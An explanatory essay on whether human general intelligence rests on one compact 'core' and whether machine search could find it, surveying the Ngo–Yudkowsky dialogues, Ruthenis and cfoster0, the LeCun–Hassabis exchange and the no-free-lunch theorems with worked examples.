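# Is there a single core of general intelligence, and do humans show that machine search can find it?

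## What is the core-of-generality idea, and what are humans supposed to prove?

Humans have designed cars, proved theorems and walked on the Moon, all with brains that didn't evolve for any of these things. Chimpanzees have done nothing comparable, although they share most of their DNA with humans and a human brain is only about three times the size of theirs. Some artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters hypothesize that humans can master so many different subjects because they have one compact mechanism, a "core of generality", that chimpanzees lack. These forecasters often argue that since natural selection found this mechanism without foresight, a computer search should be able to find it too.

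A reference article, *General intelligence*, compares humans with animals that build. Bees make hives and beavers make dams, each by instinct, while a human who has seen both can think up a huge dam with honeycomb cells inside it. Rob Bensinger makes the same point about science in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 piece from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) No human ancestor left more children by being good at astrophysics, yet human brains can do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded MIRI, likes to say that people have a visual cortex but no Car Design Cortex.

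### Intelligence and its supposed core

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unlike domains, including new ones. Humans have a lot of it but are not perfectly general. They find walking easier than calculus, even though calculus is objectively simpler. Some problems are beyond any mind that fits inside the physical universe, such as recovering a long random string from the output of a secure scrambling function. General intelligence also differs from human-level performance, since a machine could learn a very wide range of subjects and still be worse than people at most of them.

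A core of generality is a supposed single, compact mechanism that produces general intelligence, as opposed to a large collection of separate skills. The dispute is mostly about "single" and "compact", since few people in the field deny that humans have some wide-ranging ability that other primates lack. In MIRI's *AGI ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky asserts that a relatively simple core structure explains why general intelligence exists at all, rather than only many unrelated special-purpose solutions. The article *General intelligence* makes a weaker claim, which allows for an unknown number of new mental algorithms, improvements to old ones, bigger brains and other resources that jointly make humans better at subproblems many tasks share. A set of forty such changes would not be a core in the strict sense, but it would explain the contrast with chimpanzees just as well, so the contrast alone can't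 settle whether a core exists.

### Two kinds of search

Search, in this debate, means any process that tries candidates and keeps those that score better. It needs no searcher with a plan.

In natural selection, the candidates are organisms and the score is reproductive success. Their DNA varies through copying errors and, in sexual species, through the mixing of two parents' genes. The DNA of organisms that reproduce more tends to persist because their offspring carry it. Even a small advantage can spread a variant widely over many generations. In the simplest model, which ignores chance, a variant that starts in one individual in a thousand and whose carriers leave 1% more offspring will reach half the population in about 700 generations. The process is "blind" in that a mutation spreads because it helps now, or by luck, and not because it will help with proving theorems a hundred thousand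 years later.

Gradient descent is the usual way to train neural networks, the mathematical functions behind today's AI systems. A network's behaviour depends on its numerical settings, or weights, and these are what varies. The score is the error on a set of examples, such as how badly the network predicted the next word of a text. For each weight, the procedure computes the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error would rise if that weight rose, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

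new weight = old weight − step size × slope

A network with one weight, w, can learn to turn the input 2 into the output 6 by computing 2w. Starting from w = 1, the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16 and the slope is −16. A step size of 0.05 moves w to 1.8, and the error falls to 5.76. The next step moves w to 2.28 and the error falls to about 2.07. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the error is zero. Large networks have billions of weights and are trained the same way. This is search in a looser sense than natural selection, since training adjusts a single candidate while evolution acts on a population of competing ones, but in both cases small changes accumulate because they improve a score.

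A search can also produce something that itself learns. Human DNA contains instructions for growing a brain that can learn French and chemistry, but no French vocabulary or chemistry itself. Outer search is the process that builds the learner, which is evolution for humans and AI research and training for machines. Inner learning is what the learner then does itself. In a written dialogue of September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that this split matters for generality. Genes pass on so little knowledge that each person has to learn about the world from scratch, and Ngo argued that without this bottleneck individual humans would have been much worse at novel tasks. The two processes also run at very different speeds. Quintin Pope points out in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that once culture let people pass on what they had learned in a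 lifetime, human knowledge grew far faster than evolution had ever added information to the genome.

If there is a core of general intelligence, it belongs to the inner learner. The question for machines is whether an outer search that people can run will build a learner with that core.

### The argument and its five claims

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
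2. Their general intelligence comes from one compact mechanism.
3. A blind search, natural selection, found that mechanism.
4. So search can find it.
5. So machine search can find it, perhaps soon.

The steps contain five claims that people can accept or reject separately.

| Claim | Content | How it could be false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | Something in nature has general intelligence | Only if humans lack it, which is hard to maintain given the definition |
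| Compactness | One small mechanism produces it | Humans may owe it to many separate adaptations |
| Findability | A search can reach it with decent odds | Natural selection may have succeeded by a fluke |
| Affordability | People can run a search that reaches it | Any adequate search may need more computation, or better ideas, than people have |
| Timing | Such a search will succeed soon | The missing work may take decades |

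Human intelligence may have been a fluke, and the fact that we exist is only weak evidence against this. Even if evolution almost never produced intelligence, anyone wondering about it would live on a planet where it had.

The rest of the argument doesn't require the core to be compact. Someone could think that human intelligence is a collection of several hundred adaptations and still expect machine training to produce an equally good collection. Compactness also doesn't make something easy to find. A password of twenty random characters is very compact, but even a fast computer would need longer than the age of the universe to guess it, because a nearly correct guess works no better than a completely wrong one. Searches like natural selection and gradient descent depend on partial solutions working better than none. So someone who believes in the core needs a further reason to think that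 partial versions of it are already useful.

Ruthenis and Yudkowsky both believed in a core of general intelligence but doubted that one particular search would find it. Ruthenis's *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) argues for about the strongest form of compactness, in which a system either has the core or doesn't. Ruthenis also held that nobody would reach it by scaling up language models, the text-trained networks behind chatbots. In 2021, Yudkowsky had suspected something similar about simply adding more layers to such networks.

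Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who expects general AI later than many colleagues do, grants in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that AGI must be feasible, since evolution produced general intelligence. A commenter replied that this was itself a reason to expect AGI soon, because human evolution puts a strict upper bound on the difficulty and engineers are free of many constraints that biology imposed. Benson-Tilsen agreed that evolution was very inefficient and that people would eventually need far fewer resources, but objected to the phrase "brute force". Evolution searched along many dimensions of design at once, and anyone who narrows the search to save resources may be cutting off the dimensions that mattered. A problem no harder than the one evolution solved could still be very hard. Both accept that general intelligence is possible and that search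 can find it, but they disagree about how many resources the search would take and when AGI will arrive.

### What an existence proof gives, and what it leaves out

An existence proof shows that something is possible by pointing to an example, and it need not show how to make another. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* explicitly calls humans an existence proof. It adds the premise that human thinking is just computation, and concludes that no physical law prevents people from building a second general intelligence in silicon, given enough time and resources.

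Mathematicians distinguish constructive existence proofs, which produce the object, from non-constructive ones, which show only that it must be there. Suppose the question is whether an irrational number (one that no fraction equals) raised to an irrational power can ever give a rational result. The square root of 2 is irrational. Now consider √2 to the power √2. If that number is rational, the answer is yes. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2 once more:

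(√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2

The result is 2, so the answer is again yes. An example therefore exists, but this argument doesn't show which of the two candidates it is. A constructive proof gives a specific example. The number log₂ 9, the exponent to which 2 is raised to get 9, is irrational, and √2 raised to it equals 3.

Humans fall between the two kinds. We know which objects have the property, and there are eight billion of them to examine, but we don't know how to build one. Nobody can yet work out the design by examining a brain, and the only process that has produced a brain from scratch is evolution, which ran across a whole planet for billions of years.

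*Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* treats the human brain as an upper limit on the computation that a general intelligence needs. That is fair for running a finished mind, but not for finding one. Bensinger notes in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that current machine learning uses far more computation to find its reasoners than to run them. The limit therefore doesn't show that machine search can find a general intelligence with a feasible amount of computation.

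### From 2008 to 2025

- In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, in posts that MIRI later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*.
- In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether mathematics, science and the pursuit of power all draw on the same deep problem-solving patterns, with Ngo suspecting that people lump abilities together when they don't know the mechanisms.
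- In 2023 Ruthenis recast the disagreement as one about whether general intelligence comes in degrees.
- In 2025 Abram Demski and Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, debated how many algorithmic ideas a strong mind needs, and how many of them people already have.

### Why forecasters care

One reason the question matters is that the answer affects forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. Demski reported a median estimate that was decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen and single-digit years away after talking with certain other colleagues. Much of that gap comes from disagreement about what evolution had to find. Benson-Tilsen thought that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through a very rich search, and that humans have few such ideas of their own. Demski answered that AI researchers can fail and try again as often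 as they like, and that AI systems need only become good enough at research to speed up the rest. If a single mechanism is missing, one discovery could supply it, and nobody can predict well in advance when that will happen. Forecasters could at least track progress if dozens of parts were missing.

The other reason is abruptness. In the scenario behind the 2008 debate, as Haggstrom (2013) outlined it, an AI surpasses people at building AIs and makes a smarter one, which does the same, in a spiral lasting weeks or even hours. In follow-up notes to the 2021 dialogue by Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky, the investor Jaan Tallinn pictured a "pit of generality" in the space of possible minds, where a system that gets close enough to the edge keeps improving until the result is catastrophic. Yudkowsky replied that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would clearly be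 over the edge, but was less sure about anything lower. Yudkowsky also distinguished the pit from a "slide", a stretch where a system gets much better merely from more computing power or training, which might or might not carry it over the edge. Tallinn observed that humans limit how sharp the edge can be, since the human genome ended up right at it.

Ruthenis distinguished between when a core forms inside a system and when its abilities later become visible, and pointed out that humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains had reached modern size. On this view, engineers could build a weak general intelligence, run safety tests on it, and learn mostly about the older specialised machinery that still controlled its behaviour. People who think of intelligence as many separate skills have less reason to fear this, because they expect the skills to appear one at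 a time.

Believers in a core don't claim to know how far off it is. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares leave the question open in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Systems like ChatGPT may need only somewhat more scale, much as human brains are enlarged versions of something like a chimpanzee's, or their design may lack an important component that no amount of practice will supply.

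## Why do some forecasters believe in a single core, and why do others deny it?

Yudkowsky notes that humans have no Car Design Cortex, and concludes that car design has something important in common with the older tasks that human brains evolved for. In a September 2021 dialogue, he and Ngo argued about how much different tasks have in common, and Yudkowsky compared such tasks to driving cars of different colours. A system trained to drive red cars very well can also drive blue ones, because steering and braking don't depend on the paint. Its trainers could perhaps teach it to refuse blue cars, but it would still have nearly everything it needs to drive them.

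Yudkowsky thinks that proving theorems, chipping stone handaxes and manipulating other people overlap much as driving a red car and driving a blue car do, at least in a mind that learned any of them in a very general way. He thinks people who don't know what the tasks share will predictably overestimate how easy it is to build an AI that does only one of them. The car comparison explains this claim but doesn't support it, because everyone already knows that paint is irrelevant to driving, while Ngo doubted that proving theorems and manipulating people are nearly that similar.

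### What the deep patterns might be

Ngo repeatedly asked what these shared "deep" problem-solving patterns were. Yudkowsky's most definite answer was a kind of search, in which a mind considers possible actions, predicts and scores their results, and looks for an action that scores well. The same person can find food in a forest and in a city through quite different movements, so something inside the person must be choosing movements according to whether they end in food. Mathematicians do something similar when they prove a small theorem because it would help with a bigger one.

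That recipe is short, but it may account for little of a mind's ability. To predict what a chemical or a rival will do, a mind needs to know a lot about chemistry or people, and the recipe contains none of that knowledge. Yudkowsky claimed to have a more detailed picture, but he thought most people would need something like homework exercises to see the pattern, and he didn't know which exercises to give them. In comments on a later document by Ngo, he also declined to list the abilities that systems like GPT-3 lacked, because he thought the world would not benefit from a correct public list of what AGI still needs. That may be prudent, but it leaves other people with little to check except the human example.

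The following year, Yudkowsky asserted in MIRI's *AGI ruin* that general intelligence has a simple core, and Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, based a forecast on the human case. Humans reached the Moon without many generations of natural selection for rocket engineering, and Soares expects some future AI to master physics and bioengineering without special training for its most skilled feats. Natural selection also shaped chimpanzees for survival, but they never developed spaceflight. Whatever human ancestors acquired after the two lineages split, whether one mechanism or several, must therefore have been useful far outside the conditions that favoured it.

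### Hanson's case for content

In the 2008 debate, Hanson held that a mind's power comes mostly from a large stock of specific knowledge and tools. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than two decades entering everyday facts into a database, for putting content ahead of clever design. If he is right, AI should improve roughly as an economy does, through many modest innovations by different people, and no single team should get far ahead by discovering how thinking works.

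Yudkowsky later thought that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had gone a long way towards settling his debate with Hanson. It was trained to predict the next piece of text, and it could then translate, write stories and answer questions on thousands of subjects. As Yudkowsky recalled the debate in his dialogue with Ngo, Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many domains, with little carrying over between them. GPT-3 had a simpler architecture than Yudkowsky had thought necessary and generalised further than he had argued it would. He said that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own view had been.

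This seems right about transfer between domains, but less clearly right about content. GPT-3 had a plain design, and most of its usefulness came from training on about 300 billion words and word fragments. Someone who thinks content matters more than architecture could reasonably count that as a success for their view. The 2008 debate had treated two questions as one, whether skills carry over between domains and whether ability comes mainly from design or from accumulated knowledge. GPT-3 supported Yudkowsky's position on transfer more than his position on design.

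Ngo replied that GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's position over Hanson's, but also evidence against Yudkowsky's position itself. Yudkowsky expected powerful reasoning to come with the pursuit of goals in the world, but GPT-3 could do some reasoning while hardly pursuing any goals. Ngo would have been considerably less optimistic if language models had learned to reason only after researchers trained them to act in complex simulated environments.

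Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 was mostly a huge number of shallow, memorised patterns that interact, and very unlike what natural selection had built. He also accepted Ngo's point that ignorance can make people lump abilities together. Someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the brain areas that serve them, would far too readily assume that any mind that can see can also hear.

### Is there a line between shallow and deep?

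The two of them agreed that, roughly, a system is shallow if it fails on problems slightly outside its training data. As an example, Yudkowsky wanted to say that nobody would be surprised if GPT-4 (then a future model) could multiply 27 by 18 but couldn't find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. But he admitted in the same message that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown that the two problems were very close together for a network.

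Ngo argued in the later document that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuum, with no line between them. A system that has to memorise more and more patterns does better if it represents them abstractly and infers some parts from others. For example, there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a network without room to store every sum will make fewer errors if it learns to add column by column and carry. Ngo thought the same pressure gradually produces a model of the world when the patterns come from the real world.

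Yudkowsky accepted that step, but he doubted that networks built like GPT-3 could keep improving until they thought as deeply as people, who generalise from far fewer examples. Earlier network designs had failed to learn patterns that the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, could learn, and the transformer might reach a limit too. Ngo took no strong position on how many new designs AI would need. The two therefore disagreed less than they seemed to. Their remaining disagreement was over whether a memorising system must abruptly change how it thinks before it can reason reliably about new domains.

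Yudkowsky cited humans as evidence for such a change. Ngo answered that a big new algorithm was unlikely because chimpanzee brains are so similar to human ones and the two lineages split so recently. He preferred to explain the difference by bigger brains, small adaptations for learning from others, and culture. He suggested that chimpanzees may have fairly general intelligence but never evolved to apply it to technology. He claimed that a species no more intelligent than chimpanzees, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival, would be superhuman at science. Yudkowsky found that hard to picture.

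In a follow-up conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) agreed that culture had been a threshold for humans, but they also disagreed about whether thresholds in human history are a reason to expect them in AI. Yudkowsky thought that complicated systems usually contain a few thresholds, and that AI's future looks smooth only because nobody knows it yet. Ngo replied that culture arose abruptly because humans had nobody to learn it from, and that they would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had already had a culture. He argued that AI does have such a species alongside it, since people can fill in whatever the machines can't yet do.

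### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky usually regards the difference in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein as very small, since both have human brains. Ngo used this against him:

1. AIs will be better at scientific research than village idiots before anyone builds AGI.
2. Village idiots have the core of general intelligence, which on Yudkowsky's view chimpanzees lack.
3. It would be surprising if the research ability of AIs without the core ran out in the narrow gap between village idiots and Einsteins, who have such similar brains.

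If all three are true, AIs without the core will probably become better scientists than Einstein. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a village idiot scores 90 at science and Einstein scores 100, and that the limit of coreless AI is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 200. The chance that the limit falls between their scores is 10 in 200, or 5%. Once AI has passed the village idiot, 110 points of the range remain, and 100 of them lie above Einstein, so the chance that AI also passes Einstein is about 91%.

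The same reasoning also works in reverse. Someone who is sure that coreless AI will never match Einstein must place its limit somewhere between 0 and 100, and 90 of those points lie below the village idiot. Yudkowsky took this option and rejected the first claim. He suspected that training without much general intelligence stops producing improvement somewhere below the village idiot. Ngo called that a strong prediction.

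Yudkowsky conceded that the gap seemed a little wider than he used to think, because DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the best players in the world. Beth Barnes, an AI researcher, had suggested another reason it might be wide in a comment on Ngo's document. If brains vary a lot at random, the best of a billion will be much better than the average. Ngo thought that interbreeding keeps people too similar for that, but Barnes answered that chance differences in how brains develop could still make people differ widely. The wider the gap is, the less surprising it would be for AI to stall inside it.

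Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of the rest of the conversation on what should count as science. The stereotypical village idiot may be a damaged general intelligence with parts missing, so they switched to a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was far below such a person. Ngo agreed about common sense but was much less sure about abstract scientific reasoning, and proposed an experiment: give people an economics textbook for a month, then ask them and GPT-3 what inflation is and what happens to it when a government prints money. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks, and that rearranging other people's sentences has about as little to do with scientific talent as a calculator's arithmetic does. He thought a future GPT might debate an economics professor competently, using points it had read online, and still be unable to do science.

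Yudkowsky's test for having the core was originality, such as inventing a handaxe when nobody has seen one. Ngo asked whether people at the 10th percentile invent handaxes. Yudkowsky didn't insist that they do, and said he wouldn't be surprised if the bottom tenth of humanity, left to itself, took a very long time to invent science or never did. This is a problem for the core theory, because if most people who have the core can't pass the test for it, an AI that fails the test may have it too. Ngo also pointed out that Yudkowsky didn't trust journals to recognise real science, so even well-reviewed papers from a narrow AI wouldn't count against his view, which made it harder to find a test whose result they would predict differently.

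Yudkowsky made an exception for mathematics. He told Ngo that a shallow mind might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, through breadth of memory and depth of search alone. When Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky didn't expect superhuman theorem-proving before AGI, Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine" with the idea of something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. He did not extend the exception to designing molecular machines that proteins could build.

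### Ruthenis's yes-or-no property

Ngo's continuum has no sharp point at which a system becomes general. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis argues instead that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, just as a computer is either universal or not. A universal (or "Turing-complete") computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.

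A very simple machine shows how abruptly the property can appear. The machine has a fixed set of internal states and a counter, which holds a whole number of any size. It can only add one to the counter, subtract one, or check whether it is zero. With one counter, the machine can check whether the brackets in a formula match by adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket, but there are many other computations it cannot do, however many states it has. With a second counter, it can compute anything a supercomputer can, as long as the input is suitably encoded.

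Ruthenis adds a second comparison, with probability theory. A few simple requirements for sensible reasoning under uncertainty determine the rules of probability, so every good reasoner has to follow them. Perhaps there is likewise only one way to be generally intelligent. Any mind is smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to summarise, treating a mass of traders as a market or a series of chess moves as a strategy. These summaries follow their own rules (a ball doesn't behave like an atom), and no mind can know beforehand what the next set of rules will be, so it needs to be able to model anything. Ruthenis thinks humans can, at least with pen and paper.

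Pressed by commenters, Ruthenis narrowed this down to two requirements. A general intelligence must be able to build new concepts of any kind, and it needs a planner that can use each new concept as soon as it exists. Suppose that someone loses all memory of tic-tac-toe, reads the rules, and has an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. Most people would win easily. Ruthenis thinks they would see from the rules almost at once that the centre square is valuable, without playing thousands of practice games in their heads. An animal that meets a new fruit, by contrast, has to taste it, and learns what the fruit is and whether to eat it at the same time.

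Ruthenis thought in 2023 that language models only seemed to have this ability. If a prompt gives a nonsense word the value −1 and asks for 3 plus that word, a language model answers 2. The word is new, but the model has a ready-made slot for variables and puts the word there. Ruthenis suspected that all of the models' apparent flexibility was slot-filling at higher and higher levels, and gave GPT-4 less than a 2% chance of being even a weak general intelligence.

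### Would a world without the property look different?

The commenter cfoster0, who doubts that such a threshold exists, asked Ruthenis what the world would look like without one. Ruthenis expected that animals would differ much more in how they think, humans would generalise less well, and much of nature would make no sense to us. We might see octopuses reliably benefit from a sequence of actions and be unable, even in principle, to work out why. In fact, people can usually explain what an animal is doing, and nobody has yet found a part of the universe that humans definitely can't model.

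An observation favours one theory over another only if that theory made it more likely, and these observations largely fail that test. As cfoster0 replied, anything that works reliably works by some lawful mechanism, and people can figure out mechanisms one piece at a time. At first, nature baffled humans as much as it did any other species. Then language and culture let people keep what they had learned, add to it and build better instruments. So someone who denies the threshold would also expect humans to understand a great deal by now, and to understand octopuses better than octopuses understand them.

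It's also unclear how anyone would recognise the opposite result. A zoologist who saw an octopus succeed by incomprehensible means would probably put it down to instinct or luck, or leave it as an open problem. A problem that humans could never solve would look much like one they haven't solved yet. Ruthenis's claim that humans would generalise less well has a similar weakness, because there is no second species with language and science to compare them with.

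Even if humans can model anything, we can't infer from that range how many parts their intelligence has. A two-counter machine is universal, although neither counter is universal on its own. Several hundred adaptations could likewise combine into a universal mind.

### A low threshold, or one with no jump

cfoster0 also objected that universality is very easy to get in computers. Programmers have built universal computers with a single kind of instruction. If minds are similar, the threshold for universality may be so low that simple neural networks had already crossed it by 1995, and all progress since then has been the slow accumulation of useful things to run on them.

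What a universal machine achieves depends almost entirely on its speed and on the programs that somebody finds for it. The two-counter machine, for example, is exactly as universal as a supercomputer but has no practical use. It can store three numbers a, b and c in one counter as 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ, which is about 590 trillion if all three numbers are 10. To add one to a, the machine has to double that total by counting the first counter down to zero while adding two to the second in each round, which takes about 590 trillion rounds.

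Ruthenis answered that general intelligence is only worth having on top of a rich model of the world and many rules of thumb, which puts the threshold much higher. If the threshold were low, programmers would have written general intelligence by hand in the last century. cfoster0 replied that hand-written symbolic AI did work, giving us programming languages, planning software, algebra systems and proof assistants, but people stopped calling these AI once they were ordinary. Engineers have also combined universal computers with planning programs for decades without producing a great leap.

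Another commenter agreed that universality is all or nothing but expected no leap from it. The commenter thought that underlying properties, such as the complexity and generality of a system's learned rules, probably grow smoothly, and that universality arrives when they pass a certain level. Language models might already have passed it. Ruthenis thought that crossing the threshold would matter because a system could then build chains of its own concepts without waiting for trial and error to correct it. The commenter wasn't convinced that this feedback would be much stronger than existing kinds, such as AI that helps people do AI research. Ruthenis admitted that the answer depends on whether existing scientific data are enough to pin down new laws and technologies. If they aren't, even a very good thinker has to wait for experiments.

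Another comment on Ruthenis's post showed how smooth growth and a sudden change could go together. If each advance leads to r times as much further progress, and that progress leads to more in turn, an initial advance a eventually yields

a + ar + ar² + … = a / (1 − r)

When r is 0.5 the total is 2a, at 0.8 it is 5a, and at 0.9 it is 10a. Once r reaches 1, the total grows without limit. Such a system would have a threshold at 1 without having a core, because r rises steadily and nothing inside the system changes in kind.

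### Abilities that came apart

For decades people thought that logic, planning, strategic games, language and art all needed some core of generality. cfoster0 saw engineers' repeated success in building these abilities separately as a reason to doubt that the remaining ones depend on a core. Ngo started from the same evidence in 2021. The program that beat people at chess is essentially useless for real-world tasks, and the programs for Go, StarCraft and protein folding don't generalise to anything else. Ngo expected this pattern to continue with programming, theorem-proving and many kinds of scientific research.

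This is good evidence that a machine can play chess without a core. It's weaker evidence about people, who may play chess with general machinery because they have nothing more suitable, just as they do arithmetic without a calculator in their heads. Language models changed the pattern, because one network could now write essays, prose fiction and working programs. Machines had gained these abilities together, but without the rest of human intelligence.

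Some commenters on Ruthenis's post wanted to measure general intelligence directly. One predicted that, on a good test of fluid intelligence (the ability to work out new patterns rather than recall old ones), the language models of 2023 would show a modest amount and later models would steadily improve. Ruthenis favoured a test based on the history of an obscure branch of mathematics. Researchers would train an AI only on what people knew up to some date, then lead it through the later discoveries in small steps. Each step would be easy, but the AI couldn't reach the end with one lucky guess, so it would have to build new concepts and reuse them.

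### Facts and definitions

Many of these disagreements are about facts. One is whether skill at one task brings skill at an unlike task without further training, and researchers can measure how much it does. Another is whether AIs without much general intelligence stay worse at science than ordinary people. Ngo predicted that chimpanzees with human-like adaptations for cooperation and for learning from others could hold down manual jobs if they were raised in a rich culture. That is also a factual claim, although nobody can make such chimpanzees to test it.

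Other disagreements are partly about the word "core". cfoster0 thinks chimpanzees lack only language and culture, and sees no need for an extra ingredient. Ruthenis replied that this amounts to the same theory, because no species could have language and culture without the ingredient. That reply makes the core exist almost by definition, unless someone can describe it apart from its effects. cfoster0 accepts that some strategies, such as trial and error or the scientific method, work nearly everywhere, but thinks they are too abstract to explain much. In cfoster0's view, most of the improvement comes from the concrete knowledge people build up by using them.

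Hanson and cfoster0 both picture a mind as a fairly short general procedure plus a large amount of content. cfoster0 could nearly agree that there is a core if the word means a procedure that every general mind contains. But both deny that there is a core in the sense of a mechanism that accounts for most of what such a mind can do. Whether they are right depends on how capable a human would be with the procedure and almost none of the content. Children who grew up without language or human company come closest to testing this. Ngo thought they would make a fairer comparison with chimpanzees than educated adults do, but abuse or earlier disabilities may explain much of what such children can't do.

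## What does the mathematics of learning say about one general method?

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed in public about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that people think of themselves as general but "it's simply an illusion". Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun's evidence included chess, which humans play badly compared with machines because they have too little memory to search many lines of play. Hassabis was more impressed that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

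Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. Hassabis still thinks that a brain with enough time, memory and data could in principle learn anything computable, because it is roughly a Turing machine, the standard model of the universal computers that Ruthenis compared minds with. But being universal doesn't determine what a mind can learn in a lifetime.

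Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, made that objection at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, limits on memory, time and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also argue that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

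They are right about the fraction. A rule that sorts objects into two groups by 50 yes-or-no features, written out as a table, has 2⁵⁰ entries, or about 1.1 million billion. Almost no such table has a much shorter description, so a memory of a million billion bits would be too small for a typical one. But a typical table is a list of unrelated answers, with no pattern to understand. The blind spots that would matter are simple, useful patterns that people still can't learn, and counting tables doesn't show how many of those there are.

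Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the goal of AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to beat humans at anything humans do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. Most people who use the term AGI would call such a system general, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. It is also about how a system becomes so adaptable, which bears on whether there is a core of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues expect adaptability to require a variety of specialised models and modules, and doubt that one system would be the best at both predicting how proteins fold and folding laundry. Their main mathematical argument is the no-free-lunch theorem.

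### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert published a version of the theorem for learning in 1996, and Wolpert and William Macready published one for search in 1997. Both versions compare methods by their average success over every possible problem, counting each problem equally.

The smallest interesting case has three inputs, A, B and C, and an unknown rule that assigns yes or no to each. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such rules. A learner sees the answers for A and B and has to guess the answer for C. One learner, Steady, always guesses that C has the same answer as B. Another, Contrary, always guesses the opposite.

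| A | B | C | Steady | Contrary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each learner predicts C correctly under four of the eight rules. A cleverer learner would do no better, because exactly two rules fit any pair of answers for A and B, and those two rules give different answers for C.

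Search works the same way. Suppose the task is to find an input with a yes, and looking at the same input twice doesn't count as a new look. Every search method then succeeds at its first look on four of the eight rules, within two looks on six, and within three on seven. It makes no difference how the method uses what it has already seen. The general theorem, as *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) states it, is that if every function from inputs to values is equally likely, then for any two algorithms 1 and 2 and any number of looks m,

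P(values seen after m looks, using algorithm 1) = P(the same values, using algorithm 2)

A method that tries to climb towards high values therefore does no better on average than one that tries to descend.

### A world with regularities

These ties depend on counting all eight rules equally. Suppose the answers in some world never zigzag, which rules out yes-no-yes and no-yes-no. Six rules remain, and Steady is right on four of them and Contrary on two.

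In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that all search methods do equally well on a set of problems if and only if the problems are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the inputs of any problem in the set gives a problem that is also in the set. The six rules fail this test because they include yes-yes-no but not yes-no-yes. Real landscapes fail it too, since shuffling all the points on a map of the Alps would leave no slopes to climb. Igel and Toussaint think that the problem sets people care about in practice are unlikely to pass.

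In Wolpert (2020), *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert says that the theorems don't recommend treating all problems as equally likely, and that this assumption is a tool for comparing methods. How well a method does depends on how well it fits the problems it actually meets:

average success = sum over all problems of (probability of the problem × success on it)

But Wolpert also warns that the fact that the world is uneven doesn't justify any particular method. In a world that contained only the two zigzag rules, Contrary would always be right. Even the usual practice of testing several methods on held-out data and keeping the best one rests on an assumption, because keeping the worst one would do equally well on average over all possible problems.

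Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, suggest that simplicity is the assumption that suits our world. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very short program, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly don't. Fewer than one string in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string itself, so almost all problems are noise if we count them equally, whereas real data sets compress well.

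Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns even on data very different from what they were designed for. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into pictures and trained vision networks on them. The networks still generalised to new cases, even though the pictures showed nothing recognisable. GPT-3 was far more likely to produce simple number sequences than complex ones, and even untrained language models with random weights were biased towards simple sequences.

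The theorem rules out a method that does well on every conceivable problem, so any core of general intelligence must contain assumptions about the world, whether or not anyone put them there deliberately. But "expect simple patterns" is a short assumption, and a method built on it could do well in physics, farming and gossip if all three are full of simple patterns.

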